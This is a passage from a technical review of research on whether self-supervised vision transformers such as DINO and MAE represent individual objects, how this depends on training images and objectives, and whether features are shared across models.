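In *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023) clustered the keys from each model's last layer into masks and measured how well the masks recovered real objects. For COCO objects that were the only one of their category in the image, DINO's recall was 21.0% and MAE's was 16.8%. For objects in images with two of the category, DINO's recall was 5.9% and MAE's was 8.6%. MAE tended to divide an image by location, while DINO tended to divide objects into meaningful parts. Dividing by location helps to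 separate two sheep, but it also makes it easier to split a single bus in half. MAE's masks were also generally of lower quality.

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) applied the quadratic probe to images of two identical coloured blobs placed close together. MAE scored 99.0%, DINOv2 98.7%, a supervised transformer 95.5% and DINO 91.2%. When they broke up the blobs' outlines by rotating or rearranging the patches within them, MAE's best score fell to 87.3%. The signal therefore depends partly on continuous outlines and partly on cues such as proximity. Switching off attention heads that track continuous outlines often lowered the probe's score more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, though Tartaglini and Lepori call that result preliminary.

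| Study | What the test had to separate | How it read the model | Layer | MAE | Supervised | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Random patches, mostly from different categories | Quadratic probe | Best of all layers | 76.3% | 84.2% | Not tested |
| Adeli and colleagues | Overlapping objects, matched for distance | Small trained network | Last | 80.7% | 72.2%, 70.6% | 76.5% |
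| Engstler and colleagues | Two objects of one category | Clusters of keys | Last | 8.6% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| Tartaglini and Lepori | Two identical blobs | Quadratic probe | Best of all layers | 99.0% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Sabri and colleagues, on COCO | Objects of one category, matched for distance and direction | Attention weights | Selected head | 0.765 | 0.625 | 0.608 |

The figures are comparable only within a row. The last row gives AUCs, the row for Engstler and colleagues gives recall, and the others give accuracy.

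The choice of pairs probably accounts for most of the reversal. Li and colleagues used the same form of probe as Tartaglini and Lepori, and both teams took the best layer, yet MAE went from last place to first. A model scores better on random pairs if it separates categories, and on pairs from identical or same-category objects if it encodes where things are. MAE seems to do the latter well, perhaps because it has to rebuild pixels in the right places. The two teams also used models of different sizes, which may explain part of the reversal.

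The way researchers read the model matters too. On COCO, the similarity of MAE's embeddings gave an AUC of only 0.610 in the matched test by Sabri and colleagues, while attention weights in its best head gave 0.765. In principle a quadratic probe could learn the comparison that an attention head makes, because the head's score has almost the same form:

q·k = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

The matrices W_Q and W_K turn embeddings into queries and keys, but a probe learns its own matrix from examples. If only one pair in a hundred rewards separating two objects of the same category, training will favour a matrix that separates categories.

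Using only the last layer may also disadvantage some models. In the study by Li and colleagues, the supervised transformer's best layer was about 39% of the way through the network. Adeli and colleagues read their supervised models at the last layer, where much of the binding signal may have faded. This could explain part of MAE's lead in the dot task, but probably not its lead on identical blobs, where every model was read at its best layer.

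MAE's result on COCO still doesn't fit. When Singal used balanced pairs from different object instances, the probe for MAE reached an AUC of only 0.54, compared with 0.85 for CLIP. Because the pairs were balanced, an excess of different-object pairs can't explain this result. Singal tested only one layer and one probe per model, so MAE's signal may be stronger elsewhere in the network. Repeating the test across all layers would show whether it is.

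### What an interpreter may assume

It is reasonable to assume that patch embeddings in models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 contain information about which nearby patches belong together, and that this information separates objects of different categories fairly well. This supports a modest version of step 1, but a cluster of similar patches is not necessarily one object. In the late layers, a cluster labelled "sheep" may well contain two animals, and a large animal may be spread over several clusters.

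When it matters whether a model distinguishes individual objects, an interpreter should examine queries, keys and attention patterns as well as embeddings. A particular attention head may distinguish two sheep in an image even if the same feature fires on both. Someone who studied only the features in the late embeddings could miss that distinction.

An object also has properties, and grouping its patches doesn't guarantee that the model assigns those properties correctly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested this with images of 18 coloured shapes. A model might encode that an image contains something red and something square without encoding whether it contains a red square. The team measured how much a representation Z reveals about the list O of objects present:

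I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing the representation, here 39.9 bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Probes on DINOv2-Large recovered 36.8 bits (92%) from the full set of patch embeddings, but only 19.4 bits (just under half) from the class token. The patches are therefore a more reliable source than the class token for finding out which properties belong to which object.

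The 92% is weaker evidence for whole objects than it sounds, because the shapes didn't overlap and the probe could usually find the relevant shape by focusing on one patch, so it rarely had to combine distant parts. Huang and colleagues also used computer-made scenes of solid objects, where they lowered the camera so that objects hid more of each other. The share of binding information that the probe recovered, beyond what could be inferred from the list of colours and shapes, fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Singal found no effect of occlusion, but tested whether visible patches go together. Huang and colleagues tested whether a summary of the scene preserves each object's properties, which is harder when parts of the objects are hidden.

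Running the same tests on models of the same size, with the same photographs and at every layer, could settle much of the remaining disagreement. The tests should include pairs of patches from distant, dissimilar parts of one object and pairs from equally distant parts of two objects in the same category. If a probe could distinguish the two kinds of pair when neither appearance nor distance helped, that would be strong evidence that the model represents more than similar patches near each other.

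To show that the model uses whole objects, researchers would have to intervene on more than one attention head. In an image of two sheep, they could change every signal they can find that links a set of patches to the left sheep, so that it links those patches to the right sheep instead. They would then check whether later outputs, such as a count of the sheep or a description of each, changed to match. If neither changed, the model might never use the binding signal, even though a probe can decode it.

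## Whether objectness depends on the training images and the training task

Step 2 of the inference is the claim that models find objects because of how the world is structured. If so, a capable model should group patches by object whatever images it learns from and whatever task it trains on. Researchers have varied both, but most wanted to build better models, and many measured only accuracy on tasks such as classification. That accuracy can change without any change in how a model groups patches.

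### How random crops reward a model for representing one thing

A year before DINO, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argued that label-free training owed much of its success to photographs with a single subject. They studied contrastive training, which resembles DINO in matching crops of one image but also pushes crops of different images apart. Given a crop x, another crop x⁺ from the same image, and crops x⁻ from other images, it minimises:

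loss = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the model's summary of a crop, scaled so that the dot product of two summaries is at most 1, and τ is a constant, say 0.2. Suppose the only crop from another image has a similarity of 0.2 to x. If the two matching crops have a similarity of 0.8, the loss is about 0.05. If their similarity is also 0.2, the loss is 0.69.

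As with DINO, a model can give two crops of one dog similar summaries by detecting that both show a dog. But in a photograph of a kitchen, one crop may show a table and another a fridge. To lower the loss, the model must then give tables and fridges similar summaries, which helps it recognise kitchens but not the things in them.

Training on crops also teaches a model to recognize objects that are partly covered. Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how consistently a model's most relevant units respond to an object as its appearance changes. When something partly covered the object, a contrastive model scored 84.2% and a model trained with labels scored 80.9%. When the viewpoint changed, the contrastive model scored 85.2% and the supervised one 89.5%. This makes sense, since cropping an image can hide part of an object but can't change the viewpoint.

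Matching whole crops can work against grouping. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, point out that this matching encourages every patch to carry information about the whole scene instead of what is at its own location. DINOv2's Elsewhere features, which fire on a lawn because a rabbit is sitting on it, may be an example.

### Training on cluttered photographs

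To test their explanation, Purushwalkam and Gupta used the same contrastive method to train models on three image sets of roughly equal size. They then trained simple classifiers on the frozen models and tested them on PASCAL photographs, either whole or cropped to one object. The scores are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Training images | Whole photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
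| 118,000 COCO photographs | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| 118,000 objects cut out of COCO photographs | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The model trained on cut-out objects recognised single objects best and did worst on whole photographs, where a sofa in the background helps to predict a television. Purushwalkam and Gupta concluded that aggressive cropping harms object recognition unless the training images centre on objects. But the test measured only classification, and a model could classify cut-out objects well without grouping their patches.

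Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, disputed the conclusion. They trained three contrastive models, each on 118,000 images from ImageNet, COCO or OpenImages, which average 1.7, 7.3 and 8.4 objects per image. When they froze the models, each did better on tests that resembled its training images. The ImageNet model scored 68.9% on photographs of pets, compared with 62.6% for the COCO model, but the COCO model scored 80.9 on PASCAL's busier scenes, compared with 75.8 for the ImageNet model. When they retrained the networks for each task, the differences nearly vanished. On PASCAL segmentation, the three models scored 68.9, 69.1 and 67.9.

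The last result shows that cluttered photographs are good enough for practical purposes. It is weaker evidence about emergent objectness, because retraining a network on hand-drawn masks can teach it to group patches it did not group before.

Van Gansbeke and colleagues also questioned whether the table-and-fridge problem arises often. Contrastive methods usually take crops that cover 20% to 100% of a picture. Two square crops of a square picture can avoid overlapping only if their sides add up to no more than the picture's side. The smallest crop's side is about 45% as long as the picture's, so neither crop can cover more than about 31% of the picture. Few pairs have two crops that small. When the team forced crops to overlap less, the training task became harder, but performance on later tasks hardly changed. They suggest that even separate parts of a photograph share useful information,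 such as colours and viewpoint.

Part of their study comes closer to measuring grouping. They trained on COCO and added small crops covering 5% to 14% of the picture, much as DINO does. Maps of the regions that mattered for classification then covered whole objects, whereas without small crops they covered only a few distinctive parts. They also segmented images by clustering the frozen features, then matched each segment to similar ones in other images. Small crops raised the overlap with the correct categories from 41.8% to 48.1%. So a model can learn from cluttered photographs to separate object categories, and the cropping method affects how well it does so.

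### Two experiments that measured grouping

In a decisive experiment, researchers would use one objective, such as DINO's, to train two models on sets of images that differ only in how far they centre on objects. They could make the sets by cutting two windows of equal size from each of a million wide photographs, one centred on an object and the other shifted until the object sits near the edge. They would then test how well each model groups patches at every layer. The model trained on shifted windows should do much worse if objectness comes from framing, and about as well as the other model if it comes from the structure of the world.

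Nobody appears to have run this exact experiment, but Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar one in *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*. They trained DINO and several other methods on 241,000 images from each of four sources: ImageNet, COCO, captioned web pictures, and Ego4D, a collection of video from wearable cameras. They measured objectness directly by the overlap between the best attention head's map and the object in PASCAL photographs. DINO and iBOT, a variant of DINO that also predicts hidden patches, had less object-like attention maps when they learned from images not centred on one object. Objectness had a correlation of 0.72 with success at controlling robot arms.

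This is the best direct evidence that DINO's objectness depends on its training images. But the four sources differ in more than framing. ImageNet has 1,000 categories and COCO has 80, and frames from one video resemble each other. PASCAL photographs, many of which show one large object, also look more like ImageNet photographs than like video from a head-mounted camera.

Wen and colleagues then changed the task to recover objectness on cluttered images. iBOT sorts patches into 8,192 groups with no assigned meaning. With only 512 groups, the model could not keep a separate one for every small pattern, and larger, more object-like regions appeared. These regions still lacked consistent meaning, so the team also required a patch to land in the same group in two different crops. On COCO, their full method, SlotMIM, reached an overlap of 43.9%, compared with 39.3% for a version that compared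 patches only within one crop. The objects it found still depended on the images: whole objects in ordinary photographs, but smaller parts in video from worn cameras.

Geusen and Konukoglu controlled the images more tightly. They trained two models on the same COCO photographs with LeJEPA, a method that matches the embeddings of crops from the same image without pushing those of different images apart. One model was trained on random crops of the whole photograph, and the other on crops taken from around a single object. They clustered each model's final patch embeddings and compared the clusters with objects outlined by hand, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models scored almost the same, 0.298 with random crops and 0.295 with object-centred crops. Object-centred crops did improve ImageNet classification, from 47.2% to 50.3%.

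On this evidence, training on images centred on objects helps a model name objects but not separate them. The team trained each model only once, so they could have missed a small effect, and LeJEPA may respond to framing differently from DINO. The two studies also measured different things. Wen and colleagues tested whether attention picks out the main object, while Geusen and Konukoglu tested whether clusters separate individual objects in busy scenes. Photographs with one subject could plausibly teach a model to find the subject without teaching it to tell two sheep apart.

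Training a model directly to separate individual objects did improve the separation. Geusen and Konukoglu added a training term that makes patches under one mask resemble each other and differ from all other patches in the image. Together with matching crops object by object, this raised the clustering score from 0.287 to 0.409 in a shorter training run. Their complete method, which also pastes objects into new backgrounds, scored 0.422 with hand-drawn masks and 0.381 with crude regions that an older program drew from low-level image features. DINOv3, which was trained on over a thousand times as many images, scored 0.354. Training therefore doesn't require people to mark the objects, but a task that involves separating regions seems to help a great deal.

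### Head cameras, city walks and satellites

Video from head-mounted cameras, which nobody aims, offers another check on the role of framing. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained DINO on such video from three children, recorded between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Across nine tasks, a model trained on 194 hours of video from one child did about 70% as well as a model trained on all of ImageNet, and as well as one trained on a tenth of ImageNet.

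Its attention maps followed objects less closely than the ImageNet model's and responded more to backgrounds and contours. Orhan and Lake judged this by eye instead of scoring the maps against masks. A test of recognising objects against changing backgrounds supported their judgement, but that test measures task accuracy.

This result fits the view that objectness comes from how photographers frame objects, but a lack of variety in the child's recordings could explain it equally well. Models trained on small parts of ImageNet also had less object-centred attention, although the framing of their photographs was the same. Orhan and Lake suggest that a model needs to see objects against many different backgrounds, and a child's recordings show the same few rooms again and again.

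Walking-tour videos have more variety. In *Is ImageNet worth 1 video?*, Venkataramanan, Rizve and colleagues (2023) collected ten videos averaging 1 hour 38 minutes. Nine were filmed on walks through cities such as Venice and Bangkok, and one on a wildlife safari. After training on a single video, their model did better than an ImageNet-trained DINO at segmenting scenes and detecting objects. Those are task scores, so they don't establish that patches group by object without further training.

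The team also changed the task with a method called DoRA. It uses a few of DINO's attention heads as guesses about where the objects are, follows each guess through later frames, and trains the model to match what the tracking picks up. The first version of the tracking produced overlapping maps, so the team added a step that separates them. One city walk is therefore enough to train a strong model, but only with a method already designed to find and follow several distinct things.

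DINOv3's developers also trained a version on satellite images, which no photographer composes around a subject. That model would be a good test case, but the results its developers emphasise are for tasks such as estimating forest canopy height. High scores on those tasks do not show whether the model groups patches from the same building or field.

### Segmentation in a redesigned supervised model

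In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) trained a redesigned transformer, CRATE, only to classify labelled images, and its attention maps still traced objects. This is a counterexample to the idea that label-free training causes objectness, which the weak attention maps of other supervised transformers had suggested. They measured grouping by comparing the map from the best attention head with the true regions in PASCAL photographs.

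| Model | Training | Overlap, small version | Overlap, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Labels | 14.1% | 19.2% |
| CRATE | Labels | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary transformer | DINO | 27.0% | 27.3% |

CRATE closes about three quarters of the gap to DINO in the small version and about half in the larger one. The main difference lies in attention. An ordinary transformer computes queries, keys and values with three separate sets of weights, so a patch can attend to patches quite unlike itself. Each head in CRATE uses one set of weights, U, for all three, which makes the score between patches i and j:

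score = (Uᵀzᵢ)·(Uᵀzⱼ)

Two patches therefore get a high score when their embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ point in similar directions under U, and each layer pulls those embeddings closer together. An ordinary transformer could learn to do this, but its design doesn't require it.

Object-like attention therefore does not require label-free training. The result gives less support to the view that any capable learner will find objects, because the ordinary supervised transformer, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, produced much worse maps. CRATE was also trained with labels, which usually name the main thing in an image. As in DINO's original test, weak attention maps do not rule out object information in the patch embeddings.

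### Models with slots for objects

Other researchers have tried to build objects into a model's design by adding slots meant to hold one object each, like those in the theorem by Brady and colleagues. In the usual version, each image patch divides its attention among the slots, so the more of a patch one slot takes, the less remains for the others. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots. The researchers hope that the most efficient way to rebuild a scene will be to give each object its own slot.

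These models worked on simple computer-made scenes but failed on photographs. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2023) found in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* that even on realistic synthetic scenes, two leading slot models did about as well as cutting the picture into regular blocks. Larger versions did not solve the problem. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that training a model to rebuild pixels leads it to divide the picture by colour. One slot can easily rebuild a plain red ball. But if a brown and white dog lies on a brown sofa, the pixels may be easier to rebuild with one slot for brown and one for white than with one for each object.

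DINOSAUR reconstructs DINO's patch embeddings instead of pixels. It minimises ‖y − h‖², where h is the set of DINO embeddings and y is the reconstruction from the slots. Embeddings vary less within an object than colours do, so one slot can account for most of an object such as a dog. DINOSAUR was the first label-free slot model to find objects in PASCAL and COCO photographs.

DINOSAUR takes its object signal from DINO, so it is not independent evidence that learners converge on objects. A side experiment in the paper is more informative because it replaced DINO's embeddings with those of three other label-free models, including MAE, which is trained without matching crops. All three worked reasonably well. Several training tasks therefore produce embeddings that vary little within objects, which counts against explanations that rely on crops alone. But all four models were trained on ImageNet,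 so the comparison varied the training task but not the images.

### Finding objects in unfamiliar datasets

*Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2024) tested slot models on eight datasets, which ranged from computer-made shapes with odd textures to indoor scans and varied photographs. Models trained on COCO separated objects fairly well in datasets they had never seen, which suggests they had not merely memorised what COCO objects look like. Training on real photographs carried over to synthetic scenes, but not the other way round. Training on PASCAL, which has few objects per image, worked about as well as training on COCO.

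Performance on new datasets stopped improving after about 16,000 training images. That is very few for learning what objects are from scratch, which suggests that the slots mostly learn to read out a grouping already present in DINO's embeddings. The team also trained DINOSAUR's encoder from random weights, but the model still had to reconstruct the embeddings of a pre-trained model.

The transfer results are therefore mainly evidence about how general those embeddings are. The published version of *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk et al., 2025) states that "unseen" refers only to the slot model's training data, not DINO's. An object category new to the slot model may have appeared thousands of times in ImageNet. Still, ImageNet contains no computer-made shapes covered in random textures, so the grouping must rest partly on something more general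 than familiar categories. Someone who believes in natural abstractions would expect this, though simple differences in texture might also be enough to separate such shapes.

### Objects from motion

Motion provides a signal about objects that depends little on how anyone composes a picture. When a cup slides across a table, its pixels move together and the table's stay still. A program can estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames, cluster the pixels that move alike, and use the clusters as training masks, with no human labels. These clusters come close to the definition of a Spelke object. Researchers have trained encoders with such masks, but they tested the encoders on tasks such as estimating depth and detecting objects in three dimensions, so the scores do not measure how well the encoders group pixels into objects.

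Purushwalkam and Gupta had tried a related idea. They tracked regions through video and trained a contrastive model to match each region with its later appearance. Recognition of single objects rose from 70.9 to 75.9, and the model also became less sensitive to viewpoint, which a model cannot learn directly from crops of still images. This result also concerns recognition, but it shows that changing the training signal can change which properties of objects a model learns.

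Motion, too, does not always show which parts of an image belong to the same object. A parked car does not move, a walking person's arms and legs move differently from the torso, and a moving camera shifts the whole image at once. A model that learned only from motion might therefore divide images into objects differently from one that learned from still photographs.

### Whether several routes amount to convergence

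Matching crops, filling in hidden patches, classifying images with a redesigned attention layer (CRATE) and separating crude regions all produce some form of objectness. CRATE's labels name categories such as dogs but do not mark where anything is, and the other methods use no category labels. All of them rely on general assumptions to group patches, such as the assumption that similar patches belong together. If such different and weak assumptions all lead towards objects, the images probably contain a strong regularity.

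However, most of the methods that found objects relied on design choices that researchers made for that purpose. They introduced slots, tracking and smaller sets of groups, and dropped or repaired versions that didn't work. If researchers try fifty designs and publish only the ten that find objects, those ten will look like convergence whatever the other forty did. DINO and MAE are stronger evidence of convergence because their training tasks don't require finding objects. Slot models trained to reconstruct pixels are evidence against it, because they learned from the same world but grouped images by colour or into blocks.

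The approaches also pick out different things. CRATE's attention maps cover the main object in the picture, SlotMIM finds parts in video from wearable cameras, and methods that learn from motion tend to pick out whatever moves as a unit. Calling all of these "objects" makes the approaches look more similar than their masks are.

These results fit poorly with a strong version of step 2, in which any capable learner will represent objects in a readily visible form. They fit well with a weaker version, in which ordinary images make objects easy to find for a learner with a mild preference for grouping similar or persistent things. The weaker version still gives an interpreter a reason to look for objects in an unfamiliar model. But if the search fails, the cause could be the model's training images, architecture or training task, or a poor search method.

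## Whether models that find objects share the same features

Step 3 of the inference is that different models have matching features, so a label for a "dog's ear" feature in DINOv2 could also apply to another model. This step needs its own evidence because two models can group patches in the same way without sharing features.

Some researchers compare the overall geometry of two models, meaning which images each model represents as similar, while others compare individual features, which is what an interpreter needs. Suppose model A describes an image with two numbers, one for how much dog it contains and one for how much grass. A dog is at (1, 0), a lawn at (0, 1) and a dog on a lawn at (1, 1). Model B has the same three points rotated by 45 degrees, at about (0.7, 0.7), (−0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1.4). The geometry is identical because the distances between the points are the same, but neither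 of B's numbers measures only how much dog an image contains.

An interpreter who knew the rotation could still translate model A's "dog" direction into model B's. If the models matched only roughly in which images they place close together, there might be no such translation.

### Counting shared neighbours

The best-known claim about geometry is from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons: a model that has to do more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

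Their main measure takes an image, finds its k nearest neighbours in each model, and counts how many neighbours the two lists share:

overlap = |S_A ∩ S_B| / k

S_A is the set of k images closest to the chosen image in model A, and S_B is the same for model B. Suppose k is 3 and the image shows a spaniel. If its neighbours are a poodle, a fox and a cat in model A, and a poodle, a cat and a teddy bear in model B, the sets share two of their three images, so the overlap is 2/3. The final score is the average overlap across all images. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of images, or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,000 images.

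Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared vision models with language models that processed the images' captions. The similarity rose as the language models improved, but it reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that score reflects a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

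They chose this measure partly because a stricter one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), had shown only a very weak trend. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of images, and they argued that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the chosen measure constrains which points are neighbours but not how far apart they are. The measure also compares summaries of whole images, so it cannot show whether two models group patches into the same objects.

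### What survived the re-tests

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. Measures such as CKA give higher scores when embeddings have many dimensions and the test uses few images. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances of a lucky match.

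To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the images so that they no longer corresponded across the two models, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Here τ is a threshold that unrelated models would exceed no more than 5% of the time. With τ = 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

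The team applied this correction to 204 pairs, each with a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which points are neighbours but not on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

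Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. With 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models may have the same ones because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection was enlarged to 15 million images. But two image models, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, or two text models still had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

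This is fairly good news for step 3, because the collapse affects comparisons between images and text, and interpreting vision models mostly requires vision models to agree with each other. Koepke and colleagues also found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 rank the distances between ImageNet photographs similarly, with a correlation of about 0.82. But those two models have closely related training methods, so their agreement is weak evidence about learners that differ more. Even when models have similar geometry, their features still have to be found, as the rotated example shows.

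### From single neurons to one dictionary

The first evidence for universality, the claim that analogous features form in different networks, was a few features that researchers had compared by hand. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) automated the comparison. It compares the units of an image generator with those of other vision models on 1,600 generated images, and keeps a pair of units if each is among the other's five closest matches. The matched units include some for edges and some for faces. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of such matches between an image generator and a model trained on captioned images, at four sizes.

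These matches show that some units correspond, but they don't show how many have no counterpart. Every match in *Rosetta Neurons* has to include a unit from the generator, so the method would miss a unit that only the other models share. Because of superposition, one neuron can take part in many features, so two models could have the same features but few matching neurons.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) compared features instead, by training one dictionary of 6,144 features on the last-layer patch embeddings of three models. These were DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with captions) and a vision transformer trained with labels. Each model has its own encoder, which turns embeddings into feature activations, and its own decoder, which turns activations back into embeddings, but all three share the same list of features.

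At each training step, a program picks one model at random, model i, and encodes its embeddings of some images. It then uses the resulting activations, Z, to rebuild all three models' embeddings of those images:

Z = encoderᵢ(A⁽ⁱ⁾)

loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

A⁽ʲ⁾ holds model j's embeddings, and D⁽ʲ⁾ holds model j's direction for each feature. Suppose DINOv2's encoder activates feature 40 on a patch that shows a dog's ear. The loss is lower if feature 40's direction in SigLIP helps rebuild SigLIP's embedding of the same patch. Training therefore pushes each feature towards the same meaning in every model.

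Training also favours features that the models share. The encoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations for each patch, so one feature can displace another. A feature common to all three models helps in all nine encoder-decoder pairs, while one that exists only in DINOv2 helps in one. The finished dictionary is therefore useful for finding shared features, but it is a poor guide to what proportion of a model's features are shared.

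The joint dictionary captured 77% of the variation in DINOv2's embeddings, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the supervised model's. Separate dictionaries for each model captured about 80% for DINOv2 and 70% for each of the other two. Some of the difference may come from information found in only one model.

### How evenly the features fire

To measure how evenly a feature is spread across the models, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it fires in each one and calculated its firing entropy:

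FE = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

M is the number of models, and pᵢ is model i's share of the feature's firings. Three invented features show the range.

| Feature | Firings in DINOv2 | Firings in SigLIP | Firings in the supervised model | Firing entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Printed label | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0.63 |
| Receding road | 980 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |

For the dog's ear, every pᵢ is 1/3, so the sum comes to log 3, and dividing by log 3 gives 1. For the receding road, the shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01:

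−(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.01 ln 0.01 + 0.01 ln 0.01) / ln 3 ≈ (0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046) / 1.099 ≈ 0.10

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features had an entropy close to 1. Another group clustered around 0.6, which is roughly what a feature gets if it fires equally in two models and never in the third. Few features scored below 0.2.

A feature can have high entropy even if it fires on different patches in each model. It could fire 300 times in each, on dogs' ears in one and on car tyres in another, and still score 1. The team therefore also measured co-firing, the share of a feature's firings in one model that occur on patches where it fires in all three. The average was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.34 for SigLIP and 0.33 for the supervised model. For roughly the hundred most important features, it was between 0.5 and 0.8.

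The averages look low partly because all three models have to agree. If SigLIP and the supervised model each independently matched DINOv2 on 52% of patches, all three would agree on only 27%. Even so, a label that fits a typical DINOv2 feature would often be wrong about a particular patch in another model.

The team's examples of shared features include colours, birds against the sky, bolts, dogs' faces without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group. So the models share some features for parts of objects and for contrasts between foreground and background. But these are selected examples from the 100 most important features, and none tests whether the models share a binding signal that separates one animal in the group from the next.

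Some features fire almost only in DINOv2. They respond to lines that converge on a vanishing point, tilted scenes, the corners and top faces of boxes, and objects at different depths. SigLIP has its own, including one that fires on both star shapes and the printed word "star", probably because SigLIP was trained on captions. Joint training discourages such model-specific features, so each model may have many more than the dictionary contains.

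The team trained and mainly tested the dictionary on ImageNet, but also tested it on close-ups of textures and photographs of celebrities. The share of variation it captured in DINOv2 held up fairly well, at 69% for textures and 75% for celebrities, but in the supervised model the share fell from 59% on ImageNet to 46% and 45%. All of these images are ordinary photographs, so the tests don't show whether the features would match on satellite images or microscope slides.

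### Whether the shared features are the important ones

An interpreter may be able to transfer only some labels between models, but Thasarathan and colleagues report that these are the ones that matter most. They measured a feature's importance by its energy, which is the squared length of its direction after multiplying it by the feature's average activation. Energy correlated at 0.63 with the number of patches on which the feature fired in all three models, and at 0.89 among features with more than 1,000 such patches.

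Part of this follows from how often each feature fires. Suppose two features are equally strong when they fire, and 30% of each one's firings occur in all three models. If one fires on 10,000 patches and the other on 1,000, the first has 3,000 shared firings and the second has 300. The first also has ten times the average activation, and so 100 times the energy. The more common feature therefore looks both more shared and more important, even though the same proportion of each feature's firings is shared.

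A much larger comparison found almost no link. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran 162 models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in the layer before the output, then broke the resulting similarity table into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might have high weights for animals and another for shiny things. The team matched dimensions between every pair of models and scored each dimension by how well it fit its matches, after correcting for chance.

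They measured a dimension's importance by removing it and checking how much worse the remaining dimensions accounted for the similarities. The correlation between sharing and importance was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions and 0.08 within a typical model. Dimensions specific to one model therefore contributed about as much to its geometry as shared ones. This is the better evidence on the question, since being active on more images cannot by itself raise a dimension's sharing score. But 50 broad dimensions are much coarser than thousands of sparse features, and the method cannot recover features in superposition.

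The dimension most shared across models scored 0.54 out of 1. Repeated runs of the analysis on one model reached only about 0.84, so 0.54 is 64% of what was attainable. Shared dimensions were easier to interpret. People saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

Mahner and colleagues found that neither architecture nor model size explained how much a model shared with the others. Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores, which suggests that it matters little which web photographs are used. Training on very different images may matter more. In a separate comparison of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of those trained on varied objects.

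### How far two dictionaries of one model differ

Thasarathan and colleagues also checked whether the features in their joint dictionary appear in dictionaries trained on each model separately. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was above 0.5. They found matches for 23% of the joint features in SigLIP's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the supervised model's. Randomly generated directions had no matches, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so some of the matched features may be only loosely similar.

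The team suggests that joint training discovers features that separate training can miss. A less interesting possibility is that any two dictionaries differ this much, even when they describe the same model.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same images several times, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting dictionaries D and D′:

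stability = the highest possible average of cos(Dᵢ, D′ₘ₍ᵢ₎) over all features i

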